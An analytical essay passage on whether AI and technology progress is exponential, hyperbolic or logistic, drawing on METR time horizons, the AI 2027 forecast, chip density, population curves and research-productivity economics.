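METR's exponential and Felten's straight line turn out to be close relatives. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and began with a version of the formula in which every AI has the same β. This is an Elo system with tasks in place of opponents. The AI's rating is α, a task's rating is the logarithm of its human time, and the horizon is what one gets by exponentiating the AI's rating. With β at 0.6, each doubling of the horizon improves the odds by as much as about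 100 Elo points. An AI whose horizon doubles every seven months could equally be said to gain 100 points every seven months. (The Epoch Capabilities Index, a similar measure, leaves its scores in points.)

So a claim that AI improves exponentially in software while chess programs improve only linearly may just reflect the custom of reporting horizons on one scale and chess ratings on the other.

### How much a human minute measures

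Hours are easier to understand than Elo points, but an extra hour of human time doesn't always make a task harder for a machine by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The systems between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet crossed most of this flat stretch, so part of their rapid progress in minutes may have been modest progress in ability. Nguyen and Fithian dispute that each doubling represents the same gain in ability, but they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

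METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Errors in those estimates could account for part of the recent acceleration.

A later METR note by one of the original paper's main authors sets out further limits. The 95 per cent range for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the original tasks ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author could not say whether the true figure was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. Those for mathematics are similar to those on the original tasks, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

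METR's human times come from professionals who start each task with no background, like a new employee, and so take longer than somebody who knows the project. The tasks are also tidier than most work, since a program has to be able to score the result. A horizon of eight hours therefore doesn't mean that a company could hand over a day of an experienced engineer's work to an AI.

These problems affect the level of the horizon more than its long-run growth. If every human time were double what it should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that differ between short and long tasks would change the doubling time, but horizons have grown so much since 2019 that a modest error of this sort can't explain most of the growth.

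### Would a general AI have an infinite horizon?

METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Some forecasters nevertheless think the horizon must eventually become infinite, for a reason that doesn't depend on past data.

Their argument relies on METR measuring tasks by how long they take a person. An AI far better than people at software tasks of every length would succeed more than half the time on tasks that take a person a day, a year or a century. Its horizon would be infinite, because there would be no task length at which its success fell to 50 per cent. If engineers build such a system at some finite date, the horizon must reach infinity by then, so its growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The note for METR calls this a good argument.

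A second argument is that long projects all depend on the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. Doublings would then get easier as the horizon lengthens, because going from one minute to two may require new specialised knowledge, while going from a thousand years to two thousand may require only slightly better planning.

The main objection is that errors accumulate. If each step of a task carries a fixed chance of a mistake that the AI can't recover from, its chance of finishing shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises this possibility in its title. If success has a half-life of one hour, the AI completes half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks, and its 80 per cent horizon is only about 19 minutes. Halving the rate of fatal mistakes doubles both the 50 and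 80 per cent horizons, but neither becomes infinite unless fatal mistakes stop completely.

On this view, an error rate that falls exponentially produces a horizon that rises exponentially, for as long as the trend lasts. But METR's data contain some evidence that random slips don't explain every failure. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused every failure and the tasks were otherwise alike, far more tasks should have had mixed results. Many tasks seem to be either within GPT-5's abilities or beyond them, and a more capable AI could do some of the tasks that GPT-5 can't.

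Defenders of the infinite horizon also reply that a fast machine can make repeated attempts. Suppose a person succeeds at some very long task 2 per cent of the time. A machine of the same ability that works a hundred times as fast can make a hundred attempts in the same period, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. The argument assumes that the attempts are independent, that the machine can recognise when it has succeeded, and that the human success rate stays at about 2 per cent however long the task. If human success keeps falling towards zero as tasks get longer, any fixed number of attempts will eventually be too few.

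How well people do at very long tasks therefore matters a great deal, but METR's definition of the time horizon leaves out failures because it counts only the times of people who succeed. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years. Many excellent mathematicians had tried and failed, so it would be odd to call it a task that a human can do in seven years. An AI that completed half of all such tasks would have a horizon of only seven years, even though it might already surpass everybody.

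Even an infinite horizon could come from a small improvement. An AI's success rate might fall as tasks get longer but level off at 49 per cent, which would make its 50 per cent horizon finite. A successor that levels off at 51 per cent would have an infinite horizon, although it may do only two percentage points better at any given length. Ord describes this kind of infinity, which appears in the horizon but not in the underlying success rates. He adds that the successor might still lack abilities that METR doesn't test, such as creativity or learning on the job. He also doubts that a longer horizon would by itself shorten the generation time, since the horizon measures the duration of tasks, not speed.

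The argument for an infinite horizon also doesn't show when such an AI will arrive. Anyone who already believes it will arrive can conclude that the exponential must break at some point before then, but the argument gives them no reason to expect the AI any sooner.

### The curve in AI 2027

AI 2027, a widely read forecast from April 2025, put dates on this kind of growth. One of its models predicted when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The model started from an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that took 4.5 months. In its faster-than-exponential version, which the forecasters gave about 45 per cent of the weight, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before.

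The total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

A computational physicist who went through the forecast's code criticised this curve on several grounds. The 45 months don't depend on the starting horizon, so an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of human work in 2025 would still reach an infinite horizon before the end of 2029. Past that date the formula gives meaningless answers. The forecasters had also treated the 10 per cent as exact, though it determines when the curve reaches infinity. With 5 per cent that would take 90 months, with 1 per cent it would take more than 37 years, and with zero it would never happen.

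The physicist then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. The curves are almost the same over the past, but by 2030 one reaches infinity and the other reaches a few months.

The forecasters conceded that their model had important limitations and "a few outright errors", and agreed that many different curves fit the past data. After all corrections, including some of their own, one forecaster's median date for the superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to 30.

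They kept the shape of the curve. They thought they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight, mainly because of the argument for an infinite horizon. They answered the point about the nanosecond by saying that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. An AI with a much shorter horizon would therefore need a longer first doubling, and the whole curve would move to a later date.

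That answer repairs the logic, but it still requires an estimate of how much easier each doubling gets, and past horizons barely constrain that estimate. According to the note for METR, changing this one setting in the AI Futures model, from the same forecasters, can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Because so much depends on a judgement, the infinity in the curve is weak evidence for any particular date.

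### Measuring AI against human reliability

People also become less reliable on longer tasks. By METR's fit, the professionals it hired would succeed only about 3 per cent of the time on tasks that take a month, so it seems unfair to require an AI to succeed half the time before crediting it with a one-month horizon. An alternative is to define the horizon as the longest task length up to which the AI is at least as reliable as people, which is where its curve crosses theirs.

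An invented example shows how differently the two measures behave. Let x be the base-2 logarithm of a task's length in minutes. Suppose human log-odds of success are 2 − 0.3x and the AI's are 4 − bx, where b falls as the AI improves. The AI is better at very short tasks, but while b is above 0.3, its performance falls faster than the human's as tasks get longer, and the curves cross at x = 2/(b − 0.3).

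| b | Length at which AI and people are equal | Success rate of both at that length | AI's own 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 102 minutes | 50% | 102 minutes |
| 0.5 | 17 hours | 27% | 4.3 hours |
| 0.4 | 2 years | 1.8% | 17 hours |
| 0.3 | infinite | – | 7 days |

The steps in b are equal, but the second column goes from under two hours to infinity while the last reaches only a week. When b equals 0.3, the two lines are parallel, so the AI stays ahead at every task length. On a 16-hour task, lowering b from 0.31 to 0.30 raises the AI's success rate only from 72 to 74 per cent, but it moves the crossing point from about 10⁶⁰ minutes to infinity.

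An analyst who proposed the crossing point as a measure calculated it from METR's published fits. It was 269 minutes for GPT-5 and 440 minutes for the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's measure doubled every seven months over the same period. A hyperbola fitted the crossing points better than an exponential did, but that result depended heavily on which systems the analyst included. METR then published its results for Claude Opus 4.5. The slope of that system's curve almost matched the slope of the human curve, and the crossing point was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

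The analyst warned against taking this number literally, because at such lengths the chance of success on both curves is below one in 100,000, and no task in METR's collection is nearly that long. The human curve is also uncertain, because METR thinks the people it hired may not have had enough incentive to persevere. According to the fit, they succeeded on about 22 per cent of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people could manage 50 per cent, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 would drop from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. That is slightly below the 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the order of the two systems would reverse.

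The proposal is right that a comparison with people should account for how often people fail. But it relies on small differences between slopes, and Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all AI systems predicts METR's data better than a separate slope for each. With a single slope, progress would change only the first number in the formula. In the invented case, if b stays at 0.6 while the AI's first number rises from 4 to 5 and then 6, the crossing point rises from 102 minutes to 17 hours and then to 7 days. Each increase of 1 multiplies the crossing point by about ten, but it never becomes infinite.

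## Whether technology curves flatten by themselves

If machines took over all research, human limits would stop mattering, but technology might still level off because of heat, cost or a lack of customers. Some forecasters think every technology follows a logistic curve, and that today's exponential growth is only the early part of that curve. Others reply that engineers keep replacing technologies that reach their limits with new ones that can still improve.

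### How late the bend appears

Early data can't settle this. Let L be a quantity on a logistic curve with ceiling K, and let E be the exponential that matches it at the start. If L began far below its ceiling, then

L = E / (1 + E/K)

which rearranges to

L/E = 1 − L/K

The logistic is therefore below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At a hundredth of the ceiling it is 1 per cent below, and at a tenth it is only 10 per cent below. By then its growth rate has also fallen by 10 per cent, so a doubling time that began at two years is now about 2.2 years.

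A gap of that size is easy to miss, because it would take up less than 1 per cent of the height of a logarithmic chart of transistor counts from 1971 to 2021, which spans more than seven powers of ten. Yet a quantity that started out doubling every two years takes only about six years to grow from a tenth of its ceiling to half.

Estimating the ceiling is even harder, because the only evidence for it is the small gap between the measurements and the exponential. Suppose the latest measurement is 5 per cent below the exponential, give or take 5 percentage points. The ceiling could be ten times the present level, or there could be no ceiling.

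### Modis and the missing milestones

Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, argues that growth has already begun to flatten, and not only in computing. His evidence is a list of 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, which he compiled from thirteen sources about twenty years earlier. He assumes that all the milestones were equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity each one added is therefore inversely proportional to that time. For example, the cluster that includes the transistor and the structure of DNA is dated to 1950, and the internet follows 45 years later, so the cluster scores 1/45, or 0.022.

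Modis fitted two curves to these scores, a logistic and an exponential. The logistic curve has its midpoint in the 1990s, so it implies that change is now near its fastest and will soon slow down. It predicts the next milestones in 2033, 2078 and 2146. The exponential curve, which he takes to represent the singularity hypothesis, predicted five new milestones, in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. He sees nothing since the internet that compares with nuclear energy or DNA, and concludes that the exponential trend has not continued.

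That trend did fail, but it was an extreme one. Modis's horizontal axis is the milestone number, not the year. If the curve is exponential on that axis, each gap between milestones is a little under half the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite time and infinitely many milestones arrive by about 2021. Their absence is evidence against a singularity in 2021, but it has little bearing on Kurzweil's date of 2045 and none on ordinary exponential growth.

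The logistic's ceiling depends on a handful of recent points, because by Modis's account the scores begin to depart from an exponential only after the 23rd milestone. Those points depend on judgement as much as Kurzweil's do. One milestone combines the transistor, DNA, nuclear energy, the Second World War and Sputnik, and another historian could easily have split it into three. Modis also suggests that advances in AI, robotics and bioengineering might together form the 2033 milestone. If a historian dated that cluster to 2022, when ChatGPT came out, the internet would score 1/27, or 0.037. That is two-thirds higher than the score before it, so change would still be speeding up.

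*Modelling singularities in macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) fits a hyperbola to nearly the same list and obtains a singularity in 2058, give or take 18 years. The paper seems to count back from 2020, whereas Modis counted back from 2000, so the date should probably be about 2038. The list is poor evidence for either a peak of change in the 1990s or an infinity in the 2030s, because it can be fitted with curves that give either result.

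### Replacing one technology with another

Denning and Lewis (2017), in *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth*, accept that individual technologies flatten but expect computing to keep growing. Users of a new technology show it to others, so the number of users grows exponentially until few non-users remain. Companies watch for this and move to a newer technology while it is still in its steep phase. Denning and Lewis call this "technology jumping" and cite Kurzweil's succession of computing methods as an example.

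They add that growth has to continue in chips, in complete computer systems and among users, because a bottleneck at any of these levels would hold back the other two. Money connects the levels because each generation of chips needs a market large enough to pay for a more expensive factory. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law.

This also helps explain why computing has grown so much more than other technologies. A chip consists of a huge number of nearly identical parts, and twice as many parts can do twice as many steps. By contrast, nobody knows how to build a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol, which would take about six doublings of efficiency. Denning and Lewis conclude that exponential growth in computing will probably last for many more decades.

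They show how growth can outlast any one technology, but they take the supply of successors for granted. Suppose each new technology raises the ceiling tenfold and a new one arrives every nine years. Over the long run, the total doubles every 2.7 years. If the wait for a successor lengthens to 18 years and then 36, growth slows even though successors still arrive. If the wait keeps shrinking by the same percentage, growth is hyperbolic.

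*The real cost of sequencing*, a paper about the computing demands of genetics, describes Moore's law and the roughly yearly doubling of hard-drive density as many S-curves added together. This describes the past reasonably well, but a sum of S-curves can take almost any shape, so forecasting requires estimates of how often new S-curves will begin and how much each will add.

### What slowed down in chips

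Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, is the clearest case of flattening. It rose from about 5 million in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years, then levelled off at around 3.5 billion from 2002. Intel's fastest desktop processor in 2024 reached 6.2 billion in short bursts, whereas growth at the old rate would have brought clock speed to about 3,600 billion.

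The cause was heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his team at IBM worked out how to shrink transistors without increasing the power used per square millimetre. Smaller transistors also switch faster, so for decades engineers got both more transistors and higher speeds. By the 1990s the transistors were so small that current leaked through them, and they gave off more heat than Dennard's rule predicted. Faster clocks would have needed cooling that cost too much.

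Engineers responded by putting several processors on each chip. This helps only with work that can be split among them. If a tenth of a program has to run one step after another, no number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast. But many large jobs apply the same operations to different pieces of data, and these split well. According to Denning and Lewis, the speed of the fastest supercomputers doubled about every 1.3 years from 1965 to 2015, including the years when clock speed stalled.

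Transistor density slowed earlier and more gently. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, recorded the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, using data from Fairchild and then Intel. They counted transistors per square millimetre because the usual count per chip also rose as chips got bigger. Density doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that.

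A smooth exponential did not fit the data well, even with a change of rate in the middle. Six successive S-curves fitted much better, even after a statistical penalty for their extra complexity. In a typical wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely moved for three or more. This makes commercial sense because a company that has paid for a new manufacturing process wants to sell the products it makes with it for a while before paying for another. The pattern also agrees with the slower of the two doubling times, since a tenfold gain every nine years is a doubling every 33 months.

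Burg and Ausubel put the top of the sixth wave at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre. They thought another wave was due, and that density might reach its final limit after one or two more. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. It comes from a different manufacturer, so the comparison isn't exact, but density had evidently risen about tenfold again, and the top of the sixth wave was not the limit of the technology.

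Progress since then looks slower. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its newest generation in late 2025 and claims a density gain of only about 15 per cent over the previous one.

Cost is harder to trace because chip makers seldom publish it, but Rock's law allows a rough estimate of how slower shrinking affects it. If a factory's cost doubles every four years, as in Rock's law, and density doubles every two, the factory cost per transistor halves every four years, provided the factory makes the same area of chips. If density takes 33 months to double, the halving takes nearly nine years. If density takes four years to double, the factory cost per transistor stops falling. Some people in the industry think the price of a transistor stopped falling in about 2012, though Intel disputed this for its own chips.

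Buyers care more about what a chip can do than about its transistors, and growth in performance has held up better. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips was still doubling every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025. Clock speed has flattened and density growth has slowed, but useful computing per dollar is still growing quickly, so both sides of the debate over whether computing must level off can cite real trends.

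### Travel speed

The top speed of human travel followed a curve that looked even more like an approach to a singularity. The best steam locomotive of 1829 reached about 48 kilometres an hour, and a German electric railcar reached 210 in 1903. Chuck Yeager broke the sound barrier in 1947 at roughly 1,130, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961 at about 27,400.

Between those dates the average doubling time fell from 35 years to 18 and then to three. Someone who assumed in 1961 that speed would merely keep doubling every three years would have expected people to reach the speed of light in about 2007.

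The crew of Apollo 10 reached 39,897 kilometres an hour on their return from the Moon in 1969, and nobody went faster in the next fifty years. Concorde carried ordinary passengers at more than 2,100 kilometres an hour from 1976 until 2003, but airliners now cruise at about 900, much as they did in 1960.

Apollo 10 flew about 27,000 times slower than light, so the speed of light did not cause this plateau. The Earth's gravity accelerates a spacecraft returning from the Moon to close to 40,000 kilometres an hour. A crew would not have much reason to go faster unless it was travelling somewhere more distant, and no government paid for such a mission. Concorde was noisy and burned a great deal of fuel, and few people would pay its fares. Engineers could have built faster vehicles, so the plateau was not a limit of human ability, and the rising growth rate before it gave no sign that it was coming.

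### World population

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a hyperbola that fitted estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years. The curve reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date is about five weeks away, and the world has about 8.3 billion people.

Bellina and colleagues give a simplified curve in which the population in billions is 215 divided by the number of years left until 2026. The population's yearly growth rate is one divided by that number of years.

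| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 36 | 7.8 | 17% | 1.0% |

Actual population growth fell below the curve's in the 1970s, but the totals still looked close in 1980. By then the process behind the curve had already changed. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two now. More children survived, more girls went to school, contraception became easier to get, and parents in richer and more urban countries chose to have smaller families. These changes slowed growth, rather than the hunger and lack of space that someone who had seen only the logistic equation would naturally guess.

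The predicted date of the singularity had never been stable. Bellina and colleagues repeat a calculation from the 1960 paper of what earlier rulers would have predicted from the data of their own times. Charlemagne would have put the singularity 300 years in the future, and Napoleon 30.

Their own fit, to data from 1000 to 2020, moves the singularity to 2084, with a margin of error of about seven months. That margin is far too small because it assumes that population follows a hyperbola. The fitted equation gives growth of about 120 million people a year for 2020 to 2023, but the actual figure was about 75 million.

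### Sixty-two technologies

Clock speed, travel and population are famous partly because their growth slowed, so they can't show how often technologies slow down. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected costs and production figures for a larger sample of 62 technologies, from chemicals to electronics. For each one, they took the data up to some past year, forecast the later costs with six different rules, and measured the errors.

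Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer who proposed it in 1936, gave the best forecasts. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles. A general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was almost as accurate.

The two rules are hard to separate because production has usually grown exponentially. Suppose cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of total production, and total production doubles every four years. Cost then falls by 20 per cent every four years, which fits Moore's law. If yearly output then stops growing, the next doubling of the total takes nearly six years, the one after about 12 and the next about 23. Cost falls more slowly over time, even though each doubling still cuts it by 20 per cent.

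The study is good evidence that steady exponential improvement is common and not limited to computing. It is weaker evidence about whether improvement eventually levels off, because none of the six rules it compared has a ceiling, as a logistic curve does, and its records cover a few decades at most. Such data also exist only for technologies that have already succeeded for some time.

### S-curves fitted to AI

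*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) models the history of AI as three overlapping S-curves, one for each wave of enthusiasm since the 1950s, using a running total of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. In this model, the midpoints of the waves fall in 1957, 1993 and 2024, and the present wave fades between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental advance begins another. A count of AI papers from 2008 to 2023 gave similar dates.

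These data measure activity, so a year with fewer notable systems could still bring better ones. The data also stop in 2023, before the midpoint of the third wave, so the claim that AI was developing fastest in 2024 is a forecast. The model fitted much better than an exponential, but a finance model of bubbles that accelerate towards a critical date fitted the overall count almost exactly as well (168.9 against 168.6, where lower is better). Under the model, a fourth wave could already have started, since Jin and colleagues found that each wave began before the previous one ended.

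In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizon, a measure of AI ability, for 15 leading systems from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. They said that the data alone could not rule out either an S-curve or an exponential, and that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were.

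We can test their curve against later results. A logistic levels off at twice its midpoint value. The fitted midpoint falls between the releases of o3 and GPT-5, whose horizons were 94 and 138 minutes, so the ceiling should be between about three hours and a little over four and a half. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4.8 hours on the same tasks. The METR series that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed ends in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, whose horizon METR put at 16 hours or more. Even with the large uncertainty in that figure, the ceiling predicted by the simple S-curve was too low.

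It probably failed because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, whereas METR fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon. A five-minute error is small for a system with a two-hour horizon but enormous for GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds. Fitting in minutes therefore gives nearly all the weight to the last few systems, and a few points on a steep part of the curve provide little information about a ceiling.

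Their more elaborate model, which multiplies two S-curves, is still possible. The first curve is for the basic ability of language models and has its midpoint in November 2024. The second is for the step-by-step reasoning that companies began training into them in 2024, and its midpoint is in June 2026.

Growth looks exponential for longer when several components multiply together. Suppose ability is the product of three components, each of which doubles every 12 months. The product then doubles every four months. When one component levels off, the doubling time becomes six months, and when a second levels off, it becomes 12. Growth stops when the third levels off. On this view, AI needs a steady supply of new components to keep its pace, just as chips need a steady supply of new technologies to jump to.

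*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, fitted four growth curves to the more recent systems in METR's data: an exponential, one faster than exponential, one that could be either faster or slower, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The exponential reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 and the faster curve in November 2027, while the curve that levels off almost never reaches it. The analyst also fitted a curve with a finite-time singularity, and the estimated date of the singularity stayed close to the one assumed at the start.

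One of METR's researchers replied that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that an exponential or something slightly faster would fit the whole range best. The analyst added the older systems and found that the four shapes still fitted almost equally well. At least among the curves without a ceiling, the analyst found no support for growth slower than exponential. Like any analysis of early data, this one cannot rule out a ceiling well above present systems.

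### Full benchmarks

Test scores can also level off while the technology keeps improving, because no system can score more than 100 per cent. Suppose a system's log-odds of answering a question correctly start at −4 and rise by 2 every year. The log-odds follow a straight line, but the yearly scores are 2, 12, 50, 88, 98 and 99.8 per cent. Someone who saw only the scores would see an S-curve and might conclude that progress had stalled.

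When scores level off, a harder test can show whether the technology has stalled or the old test has little room left for higher scores. If the technology has stalled, scores also stop rising on tests that still have room. In 2026 leading AI systems came close to the top of ARC-AGI-2 while their scores on the newer ARC-AGI-3 were rising fast, so the limit seems to be in the older test. Clock speed is the opposite case. It has no maximum score, and a processor running at 100 billion steps per second would simply record a higher number, so its flattening reflects a stall in the technology.

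A benchmark can just as easily hide a real slowdown once systems solve almost all of its tasks, and METR's collection of tasks is nearly at that point. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the horizons increasingly depend on how analysts process the data. When METR corrected one statistical mistake, the horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20 per cent, while those of earlier systems changed less.

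The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks on a single scale, so that harder tests can still separate the best systems once they score near the maximum on easy ones. The top score was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the top score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at some 15 points a year. In September 2026, it estimated the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

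That is the best available evidence that AI as a whole had not flattened by late 2026, even if some individual tests had. It doesn't show how far away a ceiling might be. If the points measure the logarithm of some underlying ability, as Elo points do, and that ability were already at a tenth of its ceiling, the index would have slowed only from 15 points a year to 13.5. That 1.5-point difference is not much larger than the difference between Epoch AI's two estimates.

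## Whether human limits still set the pace of research

Limits on human performance can make technology level off only if research keeps getting harder and people keep doing it. Economists have good evidence that research gets harder. When computers only carried out instructions, it was safe to assume that research required people, but AI systems now do some of the research that goes into their successors.

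### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a reply to Kurzweil, Allen and Greaves (2011) argued that a machine as intelligent as a person would need software as well as fast hardware, and that nobody could write that software without understanding human cognition in depth. Neuroscience doesn't advance at a steady exponential rate. Insights arrive unpredictably during slow laboratory work, and a new theory sometimes makes researchers reconsider what they thought was settled. Researchers also need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper, which Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake. They accepted that a singularity might come one day, but not on anything like Kurzweil's schedule.

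AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three ways to get the software a singularity would require: understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, the claim that a field gets harder as it gets deeper, applies most clearly to understanding the brain, and AI companies have mostly tried to build from scratch. DeepMind needed no theory of how people think about Go to build AlphaGo Zero, and engineers keep improving language models without fully understanding how they work. A deep science of the mind has therefore turned out to be less necessary than Allen and Greaves expected, though AI research itself could still get harder as it gets deeper.

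Kurzweil replied within about a week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, since the article cited only his 2001 essay and did not address the book's arguments. That may be a fair criticism of the article, but it is irrelevant to how fast neuroscience advances. The brake also mattered more to Kurzweil's forecast than to most, because his relied on engineers copying the brain.

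Neither side measured how much human limits slow research. Economists have since tried to, by studying inventors' careers and how much research it takes to keep a technology improving.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, starts from the fact that people are born knowing almost nothing. An owner can transfer a factory by signing a document, but each new researcher has to learn the field at a limited rate. Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that researchers must first climb the giants' backs, which takes longer as knowledge grows.

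Researchers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or they can learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest. The microprocessor is an example of the second. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. According to a history that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

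Jones tested the idea on 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999, and found birth dates for about 55,000 of the inventors. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it increased in all 36 technological categories. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between patents. Age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The inventors with known birth dates were not a random sample, so the age finding is the least secure of the three.

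Jones also found that in fields where each new patent built on more earlier ones, teams were larger and inventors more specialised, but first-time inventors were no older. He argues that few people would enter a field that demanded ten more years of study for the same income. In his view, people therefore study for about as long in every field, and in fields with more accumulated knowledge they learn a smaller part of it.

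*Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) finds that the age at which people produce notable inventions rose steadily over the past century. Inventors are therefore productive for a shorter part of their lives, which reduces their lifetime output, especially if raw ability is greatest in youth.

The delay on its own looks modest. At 0.66 years per decade, a century of progress would shorten a career of perhaps forty years by 6.6 years, or about a sixth. Specialisation may be a larger burden, but it is harder to measure. Both burdens arise because each person must be taught separately. A company that has trained an AI system can copy it in full, so most of this burden would not apply to machines, even if everything else about research stayed as hard.

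### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the difficulty of research more directly. (This Jones is Charles Jones, a different economist.) They split the growth rate of a technology into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing exponentially for ever. Bloom and his co-authors tested this on Moore's law. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chip companies and equipment makers by the wage of a highly educated worker. Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose 18-fold, while transistor counts kept growing at about 35 per cent a year, so by 2014 each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971. Research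 productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years.

The size of the fall depends on whose spending is included. The most conservative measure gives a factor of 8. Including only Intel and its rival AMD gives a factor of 352, but Intel did just 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so the growth in its research is a poor guide to the industry's. Bloom and his co-authors also warn that they will have overstated the fall if they missed more research in the early years than in the later ones.

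They found the same pattern outside computing.

| What improved | Period | Growth in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

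The last row shows that research productivity fell across the economy as a whole. It should have held up if people made up for old fields running out of ideas by opening new ones, as when they moved from steam to electricity and then to semiconductors. In the version of the paper published in 2020, Bloom and colleagues write that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look".

Bloom and his co-authors count as an idea whatever improves a technology by a fixed percentage, so going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 counts for as much as going from 2 billion to 4 billion. Transistor counts grew more than a million-fold while research effort grew 18-fold, so the average researcher in 2014 added far more transistors to a chip than one in 1971. Bloom and his co-authors concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Researchers could still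 solve the problems they faced, but they needed more and more colleagues to keep the percentage growth the same.

That can't continue indefinitely with people alone, because an effective workforce that doubles every ten years will eventually outgrow the supply of people or the money to pay them.

### When machines supply the labour

Charles Jones had published an equation in 1995 that turns this problem into a forecast:

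dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

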